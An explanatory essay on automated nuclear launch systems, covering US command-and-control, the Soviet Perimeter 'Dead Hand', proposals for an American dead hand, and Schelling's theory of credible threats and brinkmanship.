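# Automated nuclear launch systems and their use for coercion

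## What would it mean to automate a nuclear launch decision?

An automated nuclear launch system is a computer system that, once someone has switched it on, can fire nuclear weapons with no further human decision. Supporters have mostly wanted such a system for retaliation, as a "dead hand" that would respond to an attack even if the attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers a use that earlier writers had largely overlooked, in which a government relies on such a system to back up threats while it takes something from a neighbour. Understanding either use requires some knowledge of how a launch order comes about today and how much of that process is already automated.

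A state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of sensors, procedures, people and communication links. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the demand on the American system as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. A machine that launches by itself makes it more likely that the forces can still launch when the leaders are dead, but it removes some of the protection against accidental or unauthorized use.

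### From the first sensor to the last order

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Planning mostly happens long before a crisis, when staffs choose targets and match weapons to them. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2019) lists the rest in roughly the order an attack would trigger them: detecting and characterising the attack, conferring and settling on a response, sending the authenticated order, and keeping control of the forces that survive.

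Automation began with detection. In the late 1950s, the United States and Canada watched for Soviet bombers with a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle. A network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) used some of the first linked computers to connect early warning with the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Then the Soviet Union built a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the bomber radars could not detect it. New radars followed in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s. Cortino and Murphy explain that satellites now detect the heat of a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Software raises the alert when a reading crosses a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the American system, at least two independent sensor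 systems must register the threat before the alert goes out, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

After an alert, people must still judge whether an attack is real. Algorithms calculate where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and automated displays show the results. Operators then confirm this information by voice with staff at the sensor sites. For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, uses the sensor data to assess how likely it is that an attack is really under way. The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive that assessment on an emergency conference call.

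The decision to use nuclear weapons has stayed with a person, because only the president can authorise it. Advisers contribute, and allies may too if there is time. Software in the command centres lays out options and their consequences.

Once the president has chosen, the process is automated again. Saltini and colleagues describe pre-programmed systems that compose an authenticated emergency action message, the coded order to the forces, at machine speed. The message can travel through the Pentagon's command centre, Strategic Command's centre in Nebraska, or aircraft that serve as airborne command posts. One of these aircraft, the E-6B, can launch land-based missiles if the underground launch centres cannot. From 1961, the United States also developed a missile that would carry a transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch codes from the sky, in case its leaders could not transmit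 at all.

Managing the forces covers training, deployment and maintenance, along with knowing which weapons are ready. Automatic reporting now tracks readiness without anyone having to ask each unit, and machine learning helps predict equipment failures. Managing the forces also covers what happens after the first exchange. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, summed up NC3 in 2024 as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order was authentic, and knowing when to stop. Stopping is a problem for an automated system designed to launch when the leadership has gone, because there may be nobody left with the authority to end the war.

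Machines have long done much of the detecting and transmitting, and a fair part of the assessing and managing. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, dates the automation of many parts of the nuclear infrastructure to the 1960s. Automating the launch decision would give machines the one step that governments have kept for people, with machinery already in place before and after it.

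This account describes the American system because the United States publishes the most about its own. Russia's system is similar in age and size, while China's is simpler and has less Cold War hardware to replace. India and Pakistan place authority in councils under their prime ministers and keep command hubs close to the political centre, which could leave a single point of failure. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that "NC3" in China refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while in American usage it covers the whole infrastructure.

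### Who could still stop a launch

The most useful way to distinguish degrees of automation is by who can still say no. Under machine-assisted warning, the current American arrangement, many people can. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) calls the early-warning systems semi-automated, since they detect and track possible launches but human operators interpret the data. An operator can doubt a reading, the NORAD commander can judge that no attack is in progress, and the president can decline to respond. If the president does order a launch, crews still have to carry it out.

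*Launch on warning* means retaliating when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. It is a policy about timing, and a state could follow it with very little automation. The same people can still stop a launch, as a Soviet watch officer showed in 1983 when he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. But they have only minutes to decide, and they must rely on instruments, without the confirmation that an explosion would give. Su and colleagues class the posture as destabilising and warn that a state may adopt it if it fears that a rival's progress in AI threatens its ability to retaliate.

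Under *pre-delegation*, a leader gives lower-level commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, so they can retaliate even if an attack kills the leader. A commander can still refuse to use the authority, and the leader can withdraw it as long as communications work. It is hard to decide how far down the chain of command the authority should go. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, the host Jordan Schneider imagines Washington destroyed and asks whether the decision should fall to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. Schwartz and Horowitz treat pre-delegation as closely related to automation, since in both cases a leader hands the decision to someone or something else.

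In a semi-automatic system, sensors and software establish that certain conditions hold, and the system then passes launch authority to people at the last step. Most accounts describe the Soviet system Perimeter this way. Only the duty crew could then stop a launch, and they would have to decide without word from their superiors and with little besides the system's own readings to tell them what had happened outside. The order of the human and machine steps also matters. Horowitz contrasts Perimeter with the American emergency message system, which a person had to activate before it automatically relayed a launch order to commanders in the field.

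A fully automatic system launches without a crew. People still make choices, but they make them earlier, when they design the system, set the conditions under which it fires and turn it on. After that, someone can stop a launch only if the designers included an override and a person can reach it in time. The adversary can also avoid a launch by not triggering the conditions, provided that it knows what they are and the sensors work.

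The phrase "human in the loop" is meant to rule out some kinds of automation. It ordinarily means that a person must make a positive decision before a weapon is used. Su and colleagues found no shared definition among governments, and some may mean a looser arrangement, "human on the loop", in which a person supervises and can intervene. States broadly agree that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but they have not said which actions that includes. The phrase covers both a president with a full briefing and a bunker crew acting on a machine's report.

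### Fixed rules, learned patterns and the power to decide

An automated launch system need not use what people now call artificial intelligence. In a paper on nuclear weapons and AI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute distinguishes two ways of building such software (SIPRI, 2024). One is a rule-based system, which follows instructions written by its developers. For example, it might raise the alert if a satellite detects a heat source above a certain level and a radar detects a ballistic path. Cold War warning systems worked this way, and missile warning still relies on such rules. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rules to see why, but somebody has to rewrite them when circumstances change.

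In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. The algorithm adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples well. The finished model then applies those parameters to new data. Large language models are made this way, as is software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which Agahi cites. That software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks. Such models can pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify, but they are much harder to inspect than hand-written rules. Horowitz points out that developers would have to use simulated data to train a model to recognise a nuclear attack, because there is no large record of real attacks.

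Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. They also report that the AI now entering NC3 is narrow, built for single functions such as monitoring or maintenance. NORAD's Pathfinder, for example, combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture so that operators can assess threats faster.

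How a program works doesn't determine what its output is used for. A very simple rule could fire a missile, while a very sophisticated model could be limited to drafting a page for a president to read. In the ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy in the US government, says he wants AI throughout warning and detection but wants the president to keep the decision to use the weapons. He rejects the view that the danger lies in using AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) at all, which people sometimes reach by confusing how a program works with what its output is used for.

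A practical test of whether a system informs a leader or replaces the leader's decision is what happens if the leader does nothing. With a tool that informs, nothing launches until somebody gives an order, whereas a system that replaces the decision launches once its conditions are met, unless somebody manages to prevent it.

The test is clear in extreme cases but less so in between. Agahi notes that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. A leader with only a few minutes to decide may never learn what the assessment left out. If the screen offers three responses, the people who wrote the software have already made part of the choice. The president can still say no, which matters a great deal, but a formal human decision can involve very little independent judgement.

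### What strategists mean by a threat that works

Automation matters to strategy because it changes how effective a threat is. *Coercion* is the use of threats to change another state's behaviour. *Deterrence* is coercion that aims to stop a target from doing something it has not yet done, as when a government promises nuclear retaliation if anyone attacks its cities with nuclear weapons. *Compellence* aims to make a target do something, or stop what it is already doing. A Russian threat to use nuclear weapons unless Western states ended their military aid to Ukraine would be compellence. Schwartz and Horowitz cite reporting that US officials ran a simulation based on such a demand. Scholars generally think compellence is harder than deterrence, partly because a government that complies has to be seen giving in.

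A threat's *credibility* is how likely the target thinks the threatening state is to carry it out if defied. Threatening to answer a nuclear strike in kind is highly credible, while threatening to start a nuclear war over fishing rights has almost no credibility, however large the arsenal. Credibility differs from *effectiveness*, which is how willing the threat makes the target to comply. A government may fully believe a threat and still defy it because the stakes are too high to yield.

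Nuclear threats often lack credibility because the other side has a *second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces and command links that would survive an attack well enough to retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the usual example, provided that orders can still reach them. When two states both have this capability, whichever strikes first would also be destroyed. This condition is called *mutual assured destruction*, and the United States and the Soviet Union came to live under it during the Cold War. Horowitz expects a state's confidence in its second-strike capability to determine how much it automates, with less confident states taking greater risks.

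*Strategic stability*, in the narrow sense, is the absence of an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In the broad sense, it is the absence of war between nuclear-armed states. In 1999, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought the Kargil War without using nuclear weapons. The war was a failure of strategic stability in the broad sense, but it does not by itself show that either side had reason to launch a nuclear first strike. Pakistan started the war by moving troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new position. It was acting as a *revisionist state*, one that seeks to change the existing distribution of territory, influence or rules.

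An automated launch system can deter an attack or protect an attacker, depending on what triggers it. If it fires only after nuclear explosions on home soil and the loss of contact with the leadership, an attacker can't prevent retaliation by killing the leaders first, and a defender could argue that the system makes war less likely. But a government with identical computers and warheads could invade a neighbour and announce that the system will fire if anyone's aircraft or missiles come to the victim's aid. The system would then shield the invader from states that might have intervened. Those who see a stabilising use and those who fear an aggressive one can therefore both be right about what the hardware makes possible, and still disagree about which use a government would choose and whether anyone would believe the threat.

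## Why has automatic retaliation been thought to keep the peace?

The defensive argument for automatic retaliation is that it deters decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order a response. A state with thousands of warheads could fail to fire any of them if nobody was left to give the order, and a rival who believed this might be tempted to strike first. This worry led the Soviet Union to develop Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, from the 1970s and bring it into service in the mid-1980s. Two American writers have since proposed a dead hand for the United States, although theirs could act earlier in an attack.

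Soviet officials could point to particular American weapons and plans as threats to their leadership. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with former Soviet planners and weapons designers, conducted for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could not reach most Soviet missile fields, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. Press accounts linked PD-59, an American presidential directive, to early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said the directive would have been futile because the remaining missiles would have launched even if every leader were dead.

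### From the switch to the rockets

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public description of Perimeter. Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details.

Korobushin said that the system was normally off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. According to Blair, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, activates it by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that the General Staff withholds so that lower ranks cannot launch missiles on their own. With that part, the bunker can order a launch without hearing from Moscow again.

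The system then checks for evidence that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet soil. Korobushin listed sensors for light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure from a blast), and other accounts include seismic sensors. Because all of these respond to explosions, a false radar track or a mistaken satellite reading would not be enough to set them off.

Perimeter also checks whether the General Staff is still in contact. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats *Wired* magazine's account of what happens next. If there is still contact and 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, because officials are presumed to be alive and able to order a launch themselves. If contact is lost, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker, who might be a minister who went there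 for the crisis or a 25-year-old just out of the military academy.

David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the system, described the bunker in an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009). Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They had to confirm that the switch was on, all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and seismic and other instruments showed nuclear strikes. If all three conditions held, they had the authority to launch the retaliation.

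Their order still had to reach missiles thousands of miles apart, even though nuclear explosions would probably have destroyed the ordinary communication links. Blair describes a buried low-frequency antenna that sends the order and unlock codes to sites as far as 600 miles away. Command rockets at those sites record the order, launch themselves and broadcast it for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. The more modern land-based missiles could receive the signal directly and fire without action by their local crews. Korobushin said that the command rockets' silos could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre of pressure, compared with over 100 for ordinary missile silos.

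The Soviet military tested this sequence on 13 November 1984. A command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The test looked to American intelligence like two ordinary missile launches 40 minutes apart.

### Where the accounts conflict

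Accounts of Perimeter agree that the command rockets existed but disagree about what could set them off. In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines that the system then in place would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later, however, Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer with more than 30 years' experience, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, including its sensors, and that two senior officials had approved it. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself, so the trigger "was never realized".

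General Andrian Danilevich, who directed work on the General Staff's main reference book on strategy, also told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet side had considered an automatic system and rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Yet in the same conversation he described a command missile that launched once seismic instruments had registered a massive hit, and he listed "automatic missiles" among the ways to send a launch order.

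Burr and Savranskaya (2009) do not settle the question in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, which they published for the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. They note that several of the officials said the automatic trigger was in service but would be active only during crises.

Some of the disagreement may come from using one name for two mechanisms. Rijmenants (2010), summarising Kataev's interview, explains that the command rockets had two trigger systems, only one of which was "Dead Hand". Burr and Savranskaya also distinguish a manual way of launching the rockets from one that relied on sensors. So one officer could truthfully say that Perimeter was in service, and another that the Dead Hand never was. This doesn't explain Korobushin's statement, which was explicitly about the sensors.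 But the records of his interview and Surikov's come from notes, and a note-taker could easily confuse a device that engineers had designed with one that the army had installed.

Other evidence suggests that the system included people. Hoffman said that the Soviets drew up plans for complete automation but dropped them because they thought it too risky. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also holds that a person had to act before anything launched. Blair's account comes closest to full automation, but it still includes a small team in the bunker to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". That team seems only to operate equipment, whereas the officers Hoffman describes weigh the evidence and may decline to launch.

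The Soviet Union most likely deployed the rockets and a bunker crew, and designed the fully automatic trigger but did not adopt it. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and Hoffman and Danilevich support his account. But Korobushin held a senior post in the relevant field, so his contrary statement leaves real doubt.

The evidence about Perimeter today is thinner still. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that the system was operational. General Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of those forces in the 1990s, described it as modernised in a 2018 interview, according to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a translation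 of a Russian news report. Russia benefits if others believe these officers, and no outsider has publicly verified their statements. Perimeter probably still exists in some form, but how much of it is automatic is unknown.

### Why a dead hand might let a leader wait

Suppose a satellite reports missiles on their way to Moscow, and the Soviet leader can't tell whether the report is true. Launching at once could start a nuclear war over a false alarm, but if he waits and the missiles are real, he may die before giving the order, and his country may never retaliate. A leader who cares about retaliation therefore has a reason to launch on weak evidence. Perimeter was supposed to remove that reason by letting him switch it on, hand the decision to the officers in the bunker and wait. Retaliation would follow without him if the missiles were real, while a false alarm would lead to no explosions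 and therefore no launch.

The same guarantee should also discourage an attack on the leaders. American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin think Perimeter was probably meant to serve both purposes (*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, War on the Rocks, 2024).

The argument is strongest for a system that must detect explosions before launching and has a crew who can refuse to launch. It also depends on the leader trusting the system enough to wait. Soviet testimony on this point is mixed. Korobushin said that the main aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. Satellites would see American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds, so the leaders could spend more than ten minutes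 deciding and still launch before the first warhead landed. The Soviet Union had spent billions of rubles on this capability, which suggests that its planners did not intend to rely on waiting.

Surikov went further, saying that the basic Soviet position was pre-emption, meaning a strike on an enemy who seems about to attack. Leaders who knew the subject doubted that their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. On this view, Perimeter was a backup in case a fast launch failed, and it would not have made anyone much more willing to wait before launching.

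Podvig disagrees about how the fast launch worked. He argues that retaliation required confirmed nuclear explosions on home territory. If he is right, the Soviets used the minutes of warning to prepare an order that they could not send until the first warheads had landed. Soviet practice would then have already included some of the waiting that Perimeter was supposed to allow.

A dead hand may not calm fears of missiles with short flight times. In the same 2018 interview in which he called Perimeter modernised, Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that if the United States placed missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to abandon retaliation for a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes. He may have been trying to frighten NATO governments, but he did not treat Perimeter as a reason to stay calm.

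There is also little evidence that Perimeter deterred the United States, partly because Moscow kept it secret. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Washington, once it knew of the system, signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly, but they give no date or document. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that James Woolsey, who had directed the CIA in the 1990s, responded to a journalist's account of the system by saying he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". If the system had changed American doctrine, a former head of the CIA would probably not have been surprised by it.

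The United States also tried to ensure retaliation by pre-delegating launch authority. According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Those conditions closely resemble Perimeter's. Such arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair wanted both countries to abandon them and take their forces off high alert, so that no leader would have to decide within minutes whether to launch.

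### The American argument from shrinking time

Lowther and McGiffin first made their proposal in 2019, in an article that the US Air Force's Air University also carries. They begin with the time a president has to respond to an attack. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, but missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, or about 15 when fired from a submarine. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power at around five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. Radar may also miss stealthy cruise missiles, because they fly low and take indirect routes.

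In that time the United States would have to detect the attack, choose a response and send the order. Lowther and McGiffin fear that this will become impossible, and that an adversary who notices may conclude that a surprise attack could succeed. In the 2024 version, they add that China and North Korea are expanding their arsenals and that Russia has suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. They also note that the president doesn't take part in the exercises that rehearse the decision.

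O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the new Russian weapons do not shorten warning time as claimed. Avangard, a manoeuvring glide warhead, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long path. The president may not know where the warheads will land, but will have more time and will probably know how many are coming. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities. It can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska, and O'Brien doubts that it could get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. He accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast endanger the capital, but they have done so for decades. In his view, Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

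This is a good reply to the claim that the strategic balance has changed, but O'Brien doesn't separately discuss the hypersonic cruise missile, the source of the six-minute figure. A fast missile fired from just offshore could reduce Washington's warning to a few minutes. The disagreement is then about whether the country needs that warning time to retaliate.

Horowitz argues that automatic retaliation does not keep the peace. He told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a state with a secure second-strike capability can cope with changes in the speed of attack because it can always retaliate afterwards. The United States has that capability in its missile submarines at sea. Danilevich gave a similar reason for the Soviet Union to do without an automatic trigger. Mobile missiles, submarines and several separate command centres would maintain a reserve, and planners thought that a tenth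 of the original arsenal could do unacceptable damage.

Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike comes only after the country has suffered a first one. That is true, but their own system would not stop incoming warheads either. A faster launch could save land-based missiles from destruction on the ground and make sure somebody gives the order. It would save American cities only if the prospect of it deterred the attack, which is also how submarines protect them.

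The case for automatic retaliation is stronger when it concerns the order to fire, because a submarine can survive an attack and still never receive that order. O'Brien answers that the government could protect the order by other means, such as using mobile command posts and redundant communications, or restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft so that the president could stay aloft for longer. Submarines could also carry a letter of last resort, in which a leader tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. Like automatic retaliation, the letter is a decision made in advance, but a human commander has to judge whether the time has come to follow it.

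Lowther and McGiffin considered alternatives in 2019. One was a stronger second strike, perhaps with land-based missiles on roads and railways, which would require radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Others were striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, or placing missiles near adversaries' borders to push them into arms control. They found drawbacks in every option and said their main concern was to make the government face the problem. But neither article explains why the submarines already at sea, with better protected communications, would not be enough.

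### Choosing the response in advance

The 2024 article in War on the Rocks describes how the American system would work. Soon after an election, in peacetime, the president would meet with advisers, study a range of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. Staff would enter those choices into the system. Lowther and McGiffin borrow the idea from a design for autonomous naval vessels, in which software interprets the sensor data but people plan the top-level decisions beforehand.

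In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than current systems do and show the president the response, chosen in advance, that best fitted the attack. The president would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest scenario on the list and authorise the response without further input from the president. Lowther and McGiffin argue that a choice made calmly, after long study, may be better than one made under extreme stress in less than ten minutes.

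That is a reasonable argument for making presidents practise, and for parts of manual mode. O'Brien himself wants software to sort intelligence and help leaders understand it, though he objects to letting a machine make the decision. He cites the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. American intelligence photographed it in 1962, first at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. Manual mode also has a risk: a president might defer to a recommended response on a screen, particularly one that he had chosen himself. Field illustrates this risk with pilots who said they would not trust an engine-fire alarm without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they reported corroborating signs that had never appeared.

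In automatic mode, a suitable response depends on how well the list fits the real attack. Danilevich, who spent years on Soviet war plans, told Hines that planners could develop a thousand scenarios and then face the thousand-and-first. The American system would have to pick the nearest match even if none was close. Someone would have to define "nearest" in software, perhaps by the number of warheads, their targets or who seemed to have fired them. These measures could lead to different responses to the same attack. The president would have approved each entry on the list, but not the choice between them.

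Lowther and McGiffin have described that choice in different ways. In the 2019 text that Air University carries, they wrote that the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat, and presented this as an advance on Perimeter. In 2024 they wrote that their approach avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority. The later wording is accurate in that people write the list of responses. But in automatic mode the software still determines that an attack is under way and which response applies, and no person has to confirm either decision.

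Field also points out that the American system, unlike Perimeter, might not wait for a nuclear explosion. In automatic mode it could respond to weapons still in flight, which would be launch on warning with no person to doubt the warning. The best argument for Perimeter was that it let a leader wait for proof. Lowther and McGiffin can't rely on that argument because they want to act before the proof arrives.

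### Several algorithms that must agree

Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is to have several algorithms of different design perform each function, such as deciding whether a heat signature comes from a missile. A result would move forward only if all the algorithms agreed; otherwise, a person would step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, because an error gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. They also note that the United States has had about three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950 and that redundant safety features prevented a nuclear explosion in every case.

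The safeguard works well if the algorithms make unrelated mistakes. If each of three algorithms raised a false alarm once in a thousand cases, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion. This calculation doesn't hold if the errors have a common cause. Developers would have to train the algorithms on simulated attacks, as Horowitz pointed out, so three algorithms of different design could learn the same mistaken assumption from the same simulations, and an event that misled one might mislead them all. The accident record is little help in judging this risk, because it shows only that bombs did not explode by mistake, not whether software might misread a warning and launch working missiles in response.

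O'Brien adds that an enemy would try to create such errors. Before a war, it would have strong reason to feed misleading data to American sensors. In a war, even a conventional one, it might destroy satellites and communication links that the nuclear warning system also uses. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that mastered the board game Go. O'Brien points out that such a program always has the exact position of every piece, while a warning system's data may be incomplete or unreliable.

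Requiring the algorithms to agree also makes retaliation less certain. If sensors fail during an attack and the algorithms disagree, the decision goes back to a person, who may have only a few minutes or may already be dead. Designers could let the system fire with some data missing, but that would make a mistaken launch more likely. Perimeter's designers faced a similar trade-off, and by most accounts they handled it by making the system wait for nuclear explosions and keeping officers in the bunker.

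### Telling the adversary

In a 2024 article, Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president switch the American system from manual to automatic only during a nuclear crisis, and notify the adversary that any strike on the United States will now bring an automatic response. They hope this will encourage restraint and help both sides step back.

A president who turns on a dead hand and announces it during a confrontation sends a coercive signal, even if the threat is purely defensive. The opponent learns that the president has given up some control over what happens next, while each side is trying to make the other yield. Lowther and McGiffin already have such contests in mind, since they complain in the same article that Russia and China are gaining the power to make the United States back down. The president would write the list of scenarios, so the system itself would not limit the threat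 to attacks on American soil.

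## Why might a machine make a nuclear threat more believable?

Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate would be suicidal, so the target has good reason to expect the leader to back down. A president who announces an automatic response in the middle of a crisis is trying to overcome this problem. Since the 1950s, strategists have looked for ways to remove the target's doubt, and most of their answers require a leader to give up some freedom to choose. An automated launch system is an extreme version of this idea.

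### Why the target doubts the threat

The economist Thomas Schelling, who applied bargaining theory to war, noted that some threats are believable without any effort. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he wrote that no one seems to doubt American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. The French president Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their article).

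An adversary may doubt a nuclear threat because the leader who made it might not carry it out after it has failed to prevent an attack. Before a Soviet attack on France, the United States benefits if the Soviet Union believes that the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. After the attack, firing those weapons would not undo it and would lead to Soviet missile strikes on American cities. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) calls choice the central problem, because a government that is still free to choose would rather surrender an ally's territory than destroy itself.

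Strategists often compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Losing is still better than crashing, so a driver can win by convincing the other that he will not swerve. One way to do that is to throw his steering wheel out of the window, but the other driver has to see this in time to turn. If both drivers throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

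A leader can also try to appear unwilling to back down. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no missiles that could reach Washington at the time. President Kennedy made a similar threat on 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when he said that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere would bring a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. This contradicted his administration's policy of keeping military responses proportionate to the attack. Schelling still found the threat somewhat believable, and thought that announcing it must have made all-out war a little more likely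 if a single missile exploded.

Neither leader had a machine that would do what he described. Each claimed he would respond without stopping to think, and the target had to judge whether that was true. Schelling thought the United States should arrange its threats so that they did not depend on guesses about a president's temper, because a government that has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy can't easily look reckless when it needs to.

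### Giving up the chance to back down

*Tying hands* means arranging to be unable to back out of a threat, or to suffer for backing out, so that others believe the threat. Schelling's classic example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. If the bridge were still standing, the enemy might advance in the hope that the defenders would retreat. Once it is gone, the defenders have to fight if attacked, so the enemy must decide whether to start that fight. A side often gains an advantage by leaving its opponent the last clear chance to avoid a clash.

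A leader may also remain able to back down but face a penalty if he does. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) uses *tying hands* in this sense and distinguishes it from *sinking costs*. A leader sinks costs by spending resources at the start that he can't recover whatever happens next, for example to mobilise troops. The spending may show that he cares about the dispute, but afterwards it gives him no further reason to fight. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty that he will suffer only if he backs down. For example, voters may punish him if he makes a public threat and then fails to act on it. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*.

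In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal do not give way when challenged. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. In practice the two kinds of signal overlap. Slantchev argues that military moves both use up resources and tie leaders' hands, so theories that treat mobilisation only as an expense leave out part of its effect. An army sent to a border costs money immediately, but its presence can also change what the leader would lose by retreating.

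Audience costs can make many threats believable, but they have a limit when the threat is nuclear. They work if backing down would hurt the leader more than carrying out the threat. A leader might well fight a small war to avoid losing an election, but a nuclear war could kill most of the voters, so it is hard to imagine a political penalty large enough to make starting one the better choice. The two ways around this limit are to remove the option of backing down and to create a danger of war that does not depend on anyone choosing it.

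### A war that nobody has to choose

Schelling developed the second approach in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He argues that a leader must usually threaten that he *will* act, because saying that he *may* act admits he is still free not to (Schelling 1980). The exception is what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly outside the leader's control. War might come from a false alarm, a panicking officer, a mechanical failure or a misunderstanding, even if both governments were trying to prevent it. The target can't dismiss that danger by pointing out that the leader would never choose suicide.

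*Brinkmanship* means deliberately raising a shared risk so that the other side gives way first. Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper further down, rather than a cliff edge where someone can decide whether to jump. A climber on the slope may slip despite his best efforts, and if he is roped to another climber, he will pull that climber down too. He can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can take another step down the slope, and the other climber may agree to his demands to make him stop.

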